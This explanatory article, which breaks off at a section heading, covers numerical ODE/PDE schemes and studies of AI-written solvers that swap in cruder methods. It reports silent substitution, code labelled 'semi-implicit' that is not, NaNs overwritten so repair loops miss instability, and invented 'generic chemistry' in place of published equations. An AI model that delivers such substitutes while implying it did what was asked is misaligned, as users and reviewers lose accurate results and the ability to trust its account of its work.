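# Crude ODE and PDE solvers delivered in place of requested numerical schemes in AI-written simulation code

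## What a numerical scheme is and what counts as replacing it

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) has derivatives in one variable, usually time. A partial differential equation (PDE) has derivatives in several, usually space and time. Most of the equations that engineers and scientists care about have no solution that can be written as a formula, so programs compute approximate ones. A numerical scheme, or scheme for short, is the rule a program uses to replace the equation with arithmetic on finitely many numbers. The same equation can be solved with many schemes, which differ in their accuracy, the amount of computation they need and the conditions under which they fail. People now ask AI coding assistants to write such programs, and an assistant may make a substitution, which means delivering a different scheme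 from the one requested without telling the user.

Suppose a user wants the temperature along a metal rod as it cools, and asks an assistant for an implicit solver. The program arrives, runs, and draws a curve that flattens smoothly with time. At its core is this loop:

```
for n in range(steps):
    u = u + dt * f(u)
```

Here `u` holds the temperatures at a row of points, `dt` is the time step, and `f(u)` is the rate of change that the heat equation assigns to each point. The loop would look the same if `u` held chemical concentrations and `f` gave reaction rates. The code is good, but it is not an implicit solver, because the right-hand side uses only values the program already has when it reaches the line.

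### Four update rules

Lecture notes from WIAS, a mathematics institute in Berlin, define a scheme as explicit if one can calculate the next value by inserting known values into a formula, and as implicit otherwise. In an implicit scheme, the next value appears on both sides of the formula, so the program has to solve an equation for it at every step.

We write the ODE as y' = f(t, y), the step size as h, and the computed value at time tₙ as yₙ. Most of what follows involves four schemes.

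```
Explicit Euler    yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h·f(tₙ, yₙ)

Backward Euler    yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h·f(tₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁)

Crank–Nicolson    yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (h/2)·[f(tₙ, yₙ) + f(tₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁)]

Classical         k₁ = f(tₙ, yₙ)
fourth-order      k₂ = f(tₙ + h/2, yₙ + h·k₁/2)
Runge–Kutta       k₃ = f(tₙ + h/2, yₙ + h·k₂/2)
(RK4)             k₄ = f(tₙ + h, yₙ + h·k₃)
                  yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (h/6)·(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)
```

The user's loop is explicit Euler. Its formula differs from backward Euler's by a single subscript, but it takes much less work per step. Explicit Euler evaluates f once per step and RK4 evaluates it four times, while backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson must solve an equation for the new value. If the equation is linear, y' = Ay with a matrix A, explicit Euler multiplies a vector by a matrix, while backward Euler must solve the linear system (I − hA)yₙ₊₁ = yₙ. If f is nonlinear, the usual tool is Newton's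 method, which solves a sequence of linear systems. Qi (2026), in *Numerical PDEs*, recommends starting from the previous step's solution. The textbook section *Implementation of multistep methods* describes this as an iteration "of uncertain expense", since the number of rounds isn't known in advance.

Schemes that require more work per step are sometimes more accurate. Patera and Yano (2014), in *Numerical Treatment of IVP ODEs. . . in a Nutshell*, call a scheme pth-order accurate if its error at a fixed time stays below C·hᵖ as the time step h shrinks, for some constant C. Both Euler schemes have order 1, Crank–Nicolson has order 2 and RK4 has order 4. Once the step is small enough, halving it therefore halves the error of either Euler scheme, quarters that of Crank–Nicolson and divides that of RK4 by about sixteen.

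Springel (2014), in *High performance computing and numerical modelling*, explains why Euler's method is only first-order accurate. Each step of size h makes an error proportional to h², and covering a time T takes T/h steps, so the total error is proportional to h. The lecture notes advise against using explicit Euler in practice because other schemes are more accurate with the same amount of computation or less.

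But backward Euler has order 1 too, and it costs more per step. Accuracy can't be the reason anyone asks for it.

### Growth factor, stability and stiffness

The reason shows up on the simplest equation there is, y' = λy. For negative λ the true solution decays, and each step of length h multiplies it by e^(hλ). Put z = hλ. Explicit Euler gives

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + hλyₙ = (1 + z)·yₙ

and backward Euler gives

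yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + hλyₙ₊₁, so (1 − z)·yₙ₊₁ = yₙ, so yₙ₊₁ = yₙ/(1 − z).

The growth factor R(z) is the number by which one step multiplies the solution. It is 1 + z for explicit Euler and 1/(1 − z) for backward Euler. A scheme is stable at a given z if |R(z)| ≤ 1, so a solution that should decay at least does not grow.

For explicit Euler and real negative λ, the condition |1 + z| ≤ 1 means −2 ≤ z ≤ 0, or h ≤ 2/|λ|. With a larger step size, the computed solution changes sign at every step and grows, while the true solution decays to zero. For backward Euler, the denominator 1 − z exceeds 1 whenever λ is negative, so the method is stable for every positive step size.

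| Scheme | Order | Main work per step | R(z) | Stable for real z ≤ 0 | One step of y' = −y from 1, h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 | one evaluation of f | 1 + z | down to −2 | 0.900000 |
| Backward Euler | 1 | one equation solve | 1/(1 − z) | always | 0.909091 |
| Crank–Nicolson | 2 | one equation solve | (1 + z/2)/(1 − z/2) | always | 0.904762 |
| RK4 | 4 | four evaluations of f | 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + z⁴/24 | down to about −2.79 | 0.904838 |

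The exact value for the last column is 0.904837. The growth factor R(z) also reflects a scheme's order, because each R(z) approximates e^z and a scheme of order p matches the power series of e^z through the zᵖ term.

The table also shows why no explicit Runge–Kutta scheme can replace an implicit one on every problem. Qi notes that R(z) is always a polynomial for an explicit Runge–Kutta scheme. A polynomial that is not constant grows without bound as z goes to minus infinity, so its size must exceed 1 somewhere. For an implicit scheme, R(z) is a ratio of polynomials, which can stay small. If an assistant delivers RK4 where the user asked for backward Euler, the user gains three orders of accuracy but loses the stability at large negative z that probably prompted the request.

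Implicit schemes aren't interchangeable either. As z goes to negative infinity, R(z) goes to 0 for backward Euler and to −1 for Crank–Nicolson. So backward Euler removes a fast transient in a step or two, while Crank–Nicolson leaves it changing sign at every step with little damping.

Real problems have many components, each with its own λ. For a linear system the relevant values are the eigenvalues of the matrix A (the rates at which its independent components grow or decay), and an explicit scheme must keep hλ inside its stable range for all of them at once. The WIAS notes work through a small example:

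y₁' = −80.6y₁ + 119.4y₂
y₂' = 79.6y₁ − 120.4y₂

A stiff ODE can have solutions that combine a component decaying like e^(−t) with one decaying like e^(−200t). By t = 0.05 the fast component has shrunk by a factor of more than 20,000 and is negligible. Explicit Euler still has to keep h ≤ 2/200 = 0.01 for the rest of the run, because a larger step would make the fast component grow again. RK4 raises the limit only to about 0.014 and needs four times as many function evaluations per step.

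A problem is stiff when its fast, decaying components force an explicit scheme to take far smaller steps than accuracy requires. WIAS traces the word to a 1952 paper by Curtiss and Hirschfelder on chemical reactions, and warns that the literature has no single definition. The test in the textbook section *Stiffness* is whether stability or accuracy determines the time step, and by that test a problem can be more or less stiff.

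The rod problem is stiff mainly because of the spatial grid. The textbook section *Absolute stability* divides a loop of unit length into m intervals and shows that the eigenvalues of the resulting system lie between −4m² and 0. Explicit Euler is then stable only if the time step h is at most 1/(2m²). With 100 intervals, that limit is 0.00005, or 20,000 steps per unit of time. Doubling the number of intervals to 200 quadruples the number of steps to 80,000. Backward Euler has no such stability limit.

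Whether an implicit scheme is worth using depends on the total computational work, which Patera and Yano give as the number of steps times the work per step. On a stiff problem, an implicit scheme needs less total work because it takes far fewer steps, even though each step takes more work. On a problem without stiffness, where accuracy requires small steps anyway, the implicit solve is often wasted effort.

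### Adaptive step control

All of this assumes a fixed step size h. Many users ask for an adaptive solver, which estimates the error of each step, rejects steps whose error exceeds a tolerance, and adjusts the size of the next step.

The estimate usually comes from computing the step twice, with schemes of different order that share their evaluations of f. WIAS gives a compact pair:

```
k₁ = f(t, y)
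k₂ = f(t + h, y + h·k₁)
k₃ = f(t + h/2, y + h·(k₁ + k₂)/4)

second order:  y + h·(k₁ + k₂)/2
third order:   y + h·(k₁ + k₂ + 4k₃)/6
```

One additional evaluation, k₃, yields a second answer, and the difference between the two answers estimates the error of the less accurate one. Call that difference err, the tolerance tol and the lower order p. If err ≤ tol, the program accepts the step. Otherwise it throws the step away and tries again. In both cases the next step length is

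h_new = α·h·(tol/err)^(1/(p+1))

where α is a safety factor, often between 0.8 and 0.9. With p = 2, α = 0.9 and an error eight times the tolerance, the cube root of 1/8 is 1/2, so the program repeats the step at 0.45 of its length. Practical codes also cap how fast h may grow or shrink. MATLAB's standard routine `ode45` runs on this principle with a pair of orders 4 and 5.

"Adaptive" and "implicit" are independent properties, and a user may need both. An adaptive explicit solver normally doesn't blow up on a stiff problem, because the error estimate jumps whenever instability sets in and the controller cuts the step. *Absolute stability* reports this behavior for the heat equation, where an explicit adaptive solver took tiny steps while an implicit one took much larger ones. So replacing an adaptive implicit solver with an adaptive explicit one tends to make the simulation slower. Replacing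 it with the user's fixed-step loop also removes the error estimate that would have revealed the instability.

### Three ways to handle space

Solving a PDE also requires choosing, before any time-stepping, how to represent a function of position with finitely many numbers. This choice turns the PDE into a large system of ODEs, which any of the four schemes above can advance. An assistant can therefore replace either the spatial representation or the time scheme. A request for "a finite-element solver" leaves the time scheme open, and a request for "an implicit solver" leaves the spatial representation open.

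Finite differences store the solution's values at grid points and replace each derivative with a difference between neighbouring values. For the second derivative on a grid of spacing Δx, the standard formula is (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/Δx², with an error proportional to Δx². Using this formula with explicit Euler in time gives the user's loop. The University of Arkansas' *Crank-Nicolson* notes show that the explicit version becomes unstable when h/Δx² exceeds 1/2, which is the same limit as before in another notation. Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler require solving a tridiagonal system at each step, in which each equation involves only one unknown and its two neighbours. A computer can solve this system quickly, but the systems that arise in two or three dimensions are harder.

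The finite element method divides the domain into small pieces, such as triangles, and builds the solution as a sum of simple functions, each nonzero on only a few pieces. The program multiplies the equation by each of these functions and integrates over the domain, rather than imposing the equation at points. This produces the weak form, which leads to a set of matrix equations. The method works well for irregular shapes and for materials that change from place to place. On a uniform one-dimensional grid with straight-line pieces, and with one common simplification of the matrices, it reduces to the finite-difference formula above. A user who received finite differences in place of finite elements could therefore get the same numbers on a plain rod, but would get different ones on an engine bracket.

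Spectral methods represent the solution as a sum of smooth functions that each span the whole domain, using sines and cosines if the problem is periodic and often Chebyshev polynomials if it isn't. Differentiating a wave only multiplies its coefficient by a known factor, so the program can differentiate a sum of waves exactly. For smooth solutions, the error falls faster than any fixed power of the grid spacing, and a few dozen terms may match the accuracy of a finite-difference grid with thousands of points. The error falls much more slowly if the solution has sharp fronts. A user who asks for a spectral method and gets a second-order finite difference on the same few dozen points loses most of the accuracy that justified such a small grid.

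### Four cases that look alike

Not every difference between a request and the delivered code replaces the scheme. One program may factorise the backward Euler matrix once and reuse it, while another solves the system from scratch at every step. Apart from rounding they produce the same numbers, so they use the same scheme. The scheme has changed when the arithmetic would give different numbers even on a perfect computer with every equation solved exactly. (An iteration that stops too early can cross this line: backward Euler with a single pass of naive iteration from the old value *is* explicit Euler.)

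By that standard, the rod program does not contain what the user asked for. The user's next move still depends on how that happened.

The assistant may disclose that it changed the scheme, for example by writing "I used explicit Euler to keep this short; keep dt below half the grid spacing squared." The user can then accept the change or send it back. Disclosure makes the substitution honest, but it doesn't change the solver. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which concerns AI agents that reproduce published studies, includes a prompt that requires agents to label any stand-in for the real method clearly. The prompt also states that disclosure earns no credit when a grader scores fidelity. A comment deep in a long file that the user has no reason to open hardly counts as disclosure.

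If the same loop is labelled "implicit solver" or delivered without comment, it is a silent substitution. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which had agents reproduce the computations of 30 physics papers, describes a replacement of this kind but does not report what the agent told its user. The task called for a full set of self-consistent nuclear structure equations. The agent instead solved a simplified Schrödinger equation in a fixed potential. Binding energies and nuclear radii came out reasonably well, but the single-particle energies were off by 6 to 14 MeV against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. Checking only the radii would not have revealed the problem. The agents date from early 2026 and stronger ones have followed, but such a replacement can escape notice whatever the model, because some outputs are insensitive to the missing part.

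A substitution can also be partial. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a paper on agents that reproduce social-science results, distinguishes code that contradicts an instruction from code that omits the instructed step. The same distinction applies to solvers. If a user requests an adaptive implicit solver, using explicit Euler contradicts the request for an implicit method, and using a fixed step size omits the adaptive step-size control.

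With a plain bug, the assistant tries to write the right scheme but gets a sign, an index or a factor wrong. In another of the tasks that Qiu and colleagues set, an agent used the right method but left out one reordering step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds and left the output window empty. Fixing a bug usually takes a small correction, whereas fixing a substitution may require a new solver.

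A coding mistake can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate replacement, though. The Arkansas notes write explicit Euler, Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler for the heat equation as a single formula with a weight of 0, 1/2 or 1 on the new time level. Someone who types 1 where 1/2 belongs has delivered backward Euler in place of Crank–Nicolson. The arithmetic is the same whether they did it by mistake or on purpose, so a reader can't tell which from that line.

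A request may be too vague to specify a scheme. "Simulate the cooling of this rod" permits explicit Euler, so an assistant that uses it has replaced nothing, even if it is a poor choice. "Use an implicit solver" rules out explicit Euler but still leaves many options. Rackauckas (2024), in *Differences Between Methods for Solving Stiff ODEs*, lists three standard families of scheme for stiff ODEs and counts almost 200 choices in one Julia library, in notes dating back to 2018. A user who had a second-order scheme in mind but didn't ask for it can complain that backward Euler is less accurate, but not that the assistant replaced a requested scheme. Qiu and colleagues found that agents tend to fill such gaps with the most common or generic option instead of working out what the problem requires.

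In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) distinguish vagueness from substitution in a benchmark for software that monitors coding agents. For one part, they deleted requirements from task documents, so that the code contained consequential behaviour nobody had specified. For another, they left the documents unchanged and planted 500 changes in the code. They kept only changes that passed the existing tests but failed a new test written for the altered behaviour. These changes show that a program can depart from its written specification and still pass its existing tests. Because the researchers planted the changes deliberately, the count doesn't measure how often assistants make such changes unprompted.

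A fallback, a simpler code path that takes over if the requested method fails, fits none of the four cases neatly. Sean Goedecke, writing about AI agents in general software, complains that they constantly add fallbacks and that a user may not know which path is running. In a solver, a fallback could be an explicit Euler step that runs when Newton's method fails to converge in the requested implicit step. The code contains the requested scheme, but whether that scheme produced the curve depends on the run.

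A plausible curve isn't enough to identify the scheme that produced it. Heat evens out along a rod under explicit Euler, backward Euler and Crank–Nicolson, and in the table above the four schemes agree to within about one per cent after a step. Qiu and colleagues stress that the coding errors they found often raised no runtime exception and produced plausible output. A correct-looking answer could therefore come from the scheme the user wanted, a disclosed change, a silent substitution, a mild bug or a vague request. Telling these apart requires comparing the wording of the request, the arithmetic that ran and what the assistant told the user about it. The assistant's account needs checking against the other two. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) graded agents on reproducing machine-learning papers, and instructed their grader to treat each agent's final report as a set of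 unverified claims and to trace every number back to the execution that produced it.

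## Which schemes AI models choose when they write solvers

When a user gives a model an equation without naming a method, the model has to choose a scheme. Its usual choice also matters to users who do name one, because a model that doesn't follow the request probably uses its default instead. The most detailed record of these defaults is *CodePDE* (Li, Marwah and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 language models wrote PDE solvers in Python.

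The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Much stronger models have come out since. They wrote solvers for five families of equation: advection (a profile carried along at constant speed), Burgers' equation, reaction–diffusion, the compressible Navier–Stokes equations for gas flow, and Darcy flow (steady seepage through porous material). The prompt gave the equation, the boundary conditions and an empty function to fill in, but didn't name a scheme. For the time-dependent problems, it also suggested taking smaller internal time steps for stability.

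Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. If a program crashed or produced infinities or NaN ("not a number") values, the model received the output and could try again up to four times.

### Burgers' equation and the explicit Euler habit

Li and colleagues counted schemes for one of the five families, Burgers' equation:

∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = ν·∂²u/∂x²

The second term makes the taller parts of a wave travel faster, which steepens the fronts, and the viscosity ν smooths them out. The domain was periodic, so whatever left at one end came back in at the other. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, read the programs and labelled the schemes.

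| Decision | Commonest choice | Models that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of space | finite differences | GPT-4.1 and o3 used more finite volumes, which track averages over cells and the flow between them |
| Time scheme | explicit Euler | DeepSeek-R1 preferred IMEX, which treats part of the equation implicitly and the rest explicitly; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5-Max and o3 used more high-order Runge–Kutta |
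| Derivative of u²/2 | central differences, which use both neighbours equally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred upwind differences, which look towards the side the flow comes from |

Some models also used spectral methods, but the paper is inconsistent about which. Its main text names DeepSeek-R1, and its appendix names QwQ-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.

The most common choices in the last two rows, explicit Euler and central differencing, are unstable together on some equations. For plain advection at speed β, central differencing turns a wave of wavenumber k into an ODE with λ = −iβ·sin(kΔx)/Δx, which has no real part. For imaginary z = λΔt, explicit Euler has |R(z)|² = 1 + |z|², so the pairing is unstable at every time step. Li and colleagues describe it as a naive baseline. *AutoNumerics*, a later paper by Du, Sun and Yang (2026), reports an error of 7 × 10¹² times the size of the solution on the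 advection problem for what is apparently the same baseline. In Burgers' equation, the viscosity ν adds a negative real part to λ, and the pairing is stable as long as the time step stays below both Δx²/(2ν) and 2ν/u², where u is the local speed.

The paper also reports that strong models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to choose "adaptive" time steps, but that label doesn't guarantee that a solver adjusts its steps to control error. Li and colleagues also call their own reference solver for reaction–diffusion adaptive, yet its code computes a step of 0.25·Δx²/ν from a stability formula and shortens it only to land on the requested output times. It never estimates an error or rejects a step.

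The habit did less harm on this problem than one might expect. The researchers' reference solver, a spectral method that treats part of the equation semi-implicitly, had a relative error of 0.000355, and the best program from each of ten of the 16 models had a smaller error. The researchers' own reference solvers for reaction–diffusion and Navier–Stokes use explicit Euler in time, which is a respectable choice when the steps are small enough.

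But "best" here means best of 32, and the researchers identified it by comparing all the programs with the known answer, which a user normally doesn't have. When they generated just one program with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made no repairs, the error on Burgers' equation was 0.01, almost 40 times that of the best of 32. Someone who asks an assistant for a solver is much closer to the single-program case.

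### Programs that run and programs that are right

Li and colleagues also ran a convergence test, which solves the same problem on successively finer grids and checks whether the answers approach a single result. GPT-4o mini failed it only 8.6% of the time, which the researchers attribute to its cautious default to simple first-order methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 wrote many more high-order solvers, and their failure rates were still fairly low. On the Navier–Stokes problem, the hardest of the five, the average failure rate was 60.5%.

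GPT-4o mini's low rate looks worse given its poor accuracy. Its best programs had relative errors of 0.993 for Burgers' equation and 1.00 for Darcy flow. A program that returned zero everywhere would have an error of exactly 1. GPT-4o mini's solutions may have converged to the wrong function.

A second group found low orders to be the norm. Fazliani and Udell (2025), in *PDE-SHARP*, built a system in which models first analyse a PDE mathematically, then write 32 candidate solvers, and then judge and combine them. They estimate a program's order of accuracy from its errors E on two grids with spacings h₁ and h₂:

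p ≈ log(E(h₁)/E(h₂)) / log(h₁/h₂)

According to one paper, most solvers generated by language models are first-order accurate, with occasional higher orders depending on the scheme and how well the model implemented it. This claim is a single sentence in an appendix on metrics, so it shouldn't carry too much weight. The order of accuracy also doesn't identify the scheme, since a second-order formula with a poorly handled boundary can measure as first order.

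Both papers mostly describe older models. The best evidence on newer ones is *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among others on 645 problems from 11 families of PDE. Models had to use one of three established finite-element libraries but could choose their own mesh, discretisation and time scheme. To pass, a program had to run, keep its error within ten times that of a baseline solver (with a small floor), and finish within three times the baseline's running time.

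Limiting running time as well as error often excludes crude schemes, because a stable first-order scheme can meet most accuracy targets only by taking enough steps, and a limit on error alone allows it to take as many as it needs.

Models often wrote code that ran, but the pass rate fell substantially once accuracy and speed counted. With one attempt and no feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 54.1% of the problems on the main library, Opus 4.7 47.8%, GPT-5.4 46.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 4.2%. Running GPT-5.4 inside agent software didn't help in this setting. It passed 44.7% with the CodePDE procedure and 43.6% with OpenHands, a general coding agent.

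These models are far more capable than GPT-4o mini, but roughly half of their solvers still missed at least one of the requirements. The pass rate doesn't show which schemes they chose, because a program can fail by using a crude time scheme, calling the library incorrectly, or imposing the wrong boundary condition.

### What planning and review change

The explicit Euler habit turns out to be fairly easy to shift. In Du and colleagues' system, GPT-4.1 doesn't start by writing code. One agent proposes ten candidate schemes for the problem, another scores them, and the system programs the best five, runs them and keeps the one that does best. The paper lists the final choice for 14 problems:

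| Type of problem | Schemes selected |
|---|---|
| Periodic boundaries (5 problems) | Fourier spectral for three; finite elements with IMEX for Navier–Stokes; explicit finite differences for shallow water |
| Fixed boundary values, diffusion-like (5) | Crank–Nicolson for three; an unspecified implicit scheme for viscous Burgers; IMEX for reaction–diffusion |
| Fixed boundary values, steady state (3) | Chebyshev spectral for all three |
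| Fixed boundary values, wave equation (1) | spectral in space, explicit in time |

The system picked Fourier methods for three of the five periodic problems that Du and colleagues list, so their claim that it does this consistently slightly overstates the result. The pattern is stronger in the second row, where all five diffusion-like problems, the kind for which users ask for implicit solvers, got a scheme that is at least partly implicit.

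GPT-4.1 was also one of the 16 models in Li and colleagues' study, and their discussion doesn't list it among the exceptions to explicit Euler. The comparison is imperfect because the boundary conditions differ and Du and colleagues told their planner to avoid unstable configurations. Still, it suggests that the plain prompt produced the model's default scheme rather than the best one it could write.

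The planner's reasons are sensible too. For two-dimensional advection, it gave the top score, 90, to a Fourier method with RK4. It gave the lowest, 45, to finite elements with backward Euler because the problem didn't justify the computation an implicit solve requires. That reason is sound, since advection isn't stiff in the way diffusion is. But the scores predicted the results poorly. The second-ranked plan blew up when it ran, and the third-ranked plan, a Fourier method with an exponential time scheme, had a residual (the amount by which a computed solution fails to satisfy the equation) about eleven orders of magnitude smaller than the first-ranked plan's.

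Reviewing code after it has run can have a similar effect. *Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) splits the work among three models. A Consultant expands the problem and suggests methods, a Programmer writes and runs the code, and a Reviewer criticises the result. The Programmer then revises the code twice. The Programmer was GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, and the Reviewer was always GPT-4.1-mini.

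The clearest example is the Sod shock tube, a standard test in which high-pressure gas bursts into low-pressure gas and sends out a shock wave. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently chose explicit Euler at first, then moved towards higher-order time schemes after GPT-4.1-mini reviewed its code. Across the three Programmers, Runge–Kutta time-stepping and a more accurate way of reconstructing the solution between grid cells both became more common with revision.

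The upgrade didn't reliably pay off. These are the mean relative errors among the runs that worked:

| Programmer | First version | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.13 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

Gemini's programs became slightly less accurate on average after review moved them off explicit Euler. This is partly because the later average includes programs that had crashed before review, some of which gave poor results once they ran. A shock also limits how much accuracy a high-order scheme can gain. Cheng and colleagues add that the better schemes need consistent fluxes and boundary values at every stage of the time step, and produce wrong answers or NaNs without them.

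### Inside some reaction–diffusion programs

Counting schemes by name can flatter a program. In Li and colleagues' reaction–diffusion problem, a quantity u spreads out and also grows:

∂u/∂t = ν·∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u)

Every model did badly here before refinement. The best programs had errors between 0.02 and 0.31, compared with 0.0023 for the reference solver. The paper prints two of the better programs in full, and neither is a plain explicit Euler solver.

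GPT-4o's program uses explicit Euler for the reaction term and Crank–Nicolson for the diffusion term, which is a sensible choice because diffusion is the stiff part. But it sets the time step to 0.1·Δx²/ν, a fifth of the largest step that explicit Euler could take on the diffusion term. At that step size, the program doesn't need to build and invert a matrix to keep the diffusion term stable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's program represents u with Fourier waves and advances the diffusion term with an exact exponential. Its comments label this semi-implicit, although the program never solves an equation for the next state. It fixes the time step at 0.000001, which a comment describes as very conservative. Explicit Euler would be stable with steps up to about 0.00000095 on a grid of 1,024 points with ν = 0.5, so this scheme also takes steps about as small as explicit Euler would need.

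A person checking only for the words "Crank–Nicolson" or "spectral" would have passed both programs, and the names are accurate. But neither program gets the benefit of large steps, which is a common reason for choosing such schemes.

Without diffusion, the reaction term can be solved exactly, and Li and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to not using this solution. Their reference solver does use it, taking half a step of exact reaction, a full step of diffusion, and another half step of reaction. When they explained the exact solution in a prompt for o4-mini and included the formula, the model's error fell from 0.144 to 0.0017, slightly below the reference solver's.

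Fazliani and Udell's account of the same equation casts some doubt on that diagnosis. Their system found the exact reaction formula at once, and the first solver still had an error of 0.166. Improving the splitting made it 0.185. Replacing explicit diffusion with Crank–Nicolson allowed steps up to 39 times larger and pushed the error to 0.301. The system then went back to the explicit version and rewrote one line, the reaction formula, so that it no longer lost precision when u was close to 0 or 1:

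u_new = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρh)·(1 − u)/(u + ε)), with ε = 10⁻¹⁰

The error dropped to 0.002, with the same time step and still no implicit solver. Li and colleagues had given o4-mini this same formula, including the small constant. Their hint may have worked as much because of how the formula was written as because of the scheme it recommended. Inferring the scheme from the size of the error is therefore risky, because rounding in one line accounted for a factor of about 80.

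### An implicit solver nobody needed, and equations nobody asked for

Models can wrongly default to implicit solvers as well as to explicit Euler. The 2025 paper *SciML Agents* tested models on ODEs that look stiff but aren't. A toy example is y' = −1000y + 999y, which has large coefficients but simplifies to y' = −y, an equation any ordinary explicit solver can handle. The models' typical error on these problems was choosing an implicit solver unnecessarily. Adding guidance to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on one subset from 21.7% to 100%.

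This is the reverse of the habit seen with Burgers' equation, but in both cases a model may be responding to surface features of the task. A bare request for a working PDE solver suggests the textbook loop, and a coefficient of 1000 suggests a stiff solver. The jump to 100% also agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that a model that chooses wrongly unprompted can often choose correctly when the prompt directs it to the relevant question.

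Sometimes the error is in the equations rather than the solver. Rackauckas described a case in 2025 in which he asked Claude to translate published benchmark problems directly. Claude wrote out the first equations faithfully, then filled in the rest with "simplified generic chemistry". Changing the integrator would not fix this error, and checking the time-stepping loop would not reveal it, because the program would be solving a different problem, possibly to high accuracy. His later experience with such tools was more favourable, so the case is best read as an example of what can go wrong rather than as evidence of how often it does.

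### Why repair loops may favour simple schemes

Most coding assistants now run their own code and fix it when it fails, which may push them towards cruder schemes when they write solvers. This is an inference, because none of the studies above tracked whether models changed schemes while repairing a program.

An implicit solver has more parts that can fail than an explicit one. Explicit Euler needs the function f and a loop. Backward Euler for a nonlinear problem also needs the derivatives of f, a matrix built from them, correct matrix rows at the boundaries, a linear solver, a stopping rule for Newton's method and a fallback for when the iteration doesn't converge. If, for illustration, each part has a 95% chance of working the first time, a program with two parts runs 90% of the time and one with eight parts runs 66% of the time.

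When an implicit solver crashes with an error message, the model can correct the mistake in the matrix or replace the implicit step with an explicit one. Both changes remove the message, so a revision loop that ends when there are no errors doesn't distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues' figures show that programs can pass a repair loop of this kind and still be inaccurate. Only 15.6% of GPT-4o mini's first programs for Burgers' equation ran without trouble. After up to four rounds of repair, all of them did, but the best of the 32 programs still had an error of 0.993.

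If a NaN appears in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reaction–diffusion program, the program prints a warning, replaces the NaN with 0.5 and continues. It also forces every value to stay between 0 and 1. An unstable run would therefore produce numbers in the physically sensible range, and no NaN would reach the repair loop.

Other results support this. In the shock-tube test, where revision brought in more elaborate schemes, two of Cheng and colleagues' three Programmers had fewer working programs after the first review than before, and recovered only after the second. Fazliani and Udell's system failed with Crank–Nicolson largely because of how it implemented the scheme. The code used a tridiagonal solver, but on a periodic domain the first and last points are neighbours, so the matrix has an extra entry in two corners and is not tridiagonal. The code also took only one reaction step and one diffusion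 step per output time, which was too coarse. Either fault could have been fixed, but the system went back to explicit diffusion, which was reasonable given that it was using measured errors as feedback.

There is also evidence against the inference. DeepSeek-R1 favoured IMEX schemes on Burgers' equation, and 71.9% of its first programs ran, against an average of 38.9% for the models with published figures. A good enough model can evidently write more complicated schemes without causing more crashes. Explicit schemes can crash too, since an unstable run eventually overflows and triggers the loop. In principle, that could push a model towards an implicit scheme. In practice, cutting the time step is an easier fix, and Du and colleagues' system does this when a program that worked on a coarse grid fails on a fine one. Yet the system ended up with implicit or partly implicit schemes for every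 diffusion-like problem on its list. It had compared schemes before writing any code, and it chose among the finished programs by their results as well as by whether they ran.

If the pressure is real, it should be strongest in the common everyday situation where a model writes one program, nobody has planned the numerical scheme, and the only feedback is an error message.

### The question these studies leave open

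Almost none of these results measure how often models replace a requested scheme with another. Li and colleagues left the choice of scheme open, as did *PDEAgent-Bench*. The systems built by Du and colleagues and by Fazliani and Udell are designed to choose one. For most of their tasks, Cheng and colleagues asked only for "a stable and efficient method". Explicit Euler may be a poor answer to that request, but it isn't a substitution. The Burgers counts therefore don't show the share of users who ask for an implicit solver and don't get one.

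The closest to a direct test is another of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, simulating fluid flow past a cylinder. Its prompt did prescribe a method, to stop the system from choosing an unsuitable one. It required an immersed boundary method, which represents the cylinder by adding a force to the equations on a regular grid. The grid had to be staggered, with velocities and pressures stored at different points, and the force had to be treated implicitly.

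The researchers gave this job to GPT-5-mini because the other models could hardly produce working code for it. Working alone, GPT-5-mini never produced a program that ran. It succeeded in 9.1% of runs with the Consultant's advice, and in 54.5% after two reviews. The revised programs that the paper examines keep the prescribed formulation, handling diffusion and the added force implicitly. However, the success rate counts programs that ran without NaNs, not programs that followed the prescribed formulation, and the researchers present the case as a qualitative demonstration.

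Another indirect clue comes from a hint that Li and colleagues gave o4-mini, which recommended splitting the equation and supplied the reaction formula. With the hint, the best program's running time rose from 192 seconds to 1,222, close to the 1,330 seconds of the reference solver, which also splits the equation and uses that formula. The model therefore probably followed the hint. However, this was one model on one problem, and the best program was picked from 32. The paper reports that program's error and running time but not how many of the other 31 followed the hint.

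To properly measure which schemes models choose, researchers would need to request a named scheme many times and read the code that comes back. None of the studies described here did this.

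## How to request a scheme and when to accept a simpler one

The request "use an implicit solver" is too vague to check code against. Backward Euler satisfies it, but so does a program that treats one small term implicitly and the rest explicitly, or one that runs a single Newton iteration per step without checking convergence. A user who wants to compare the code with the request has to specify details such as the method, which terms are implicit, and the convergence criterion.

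### From "implicit" to a request one can check

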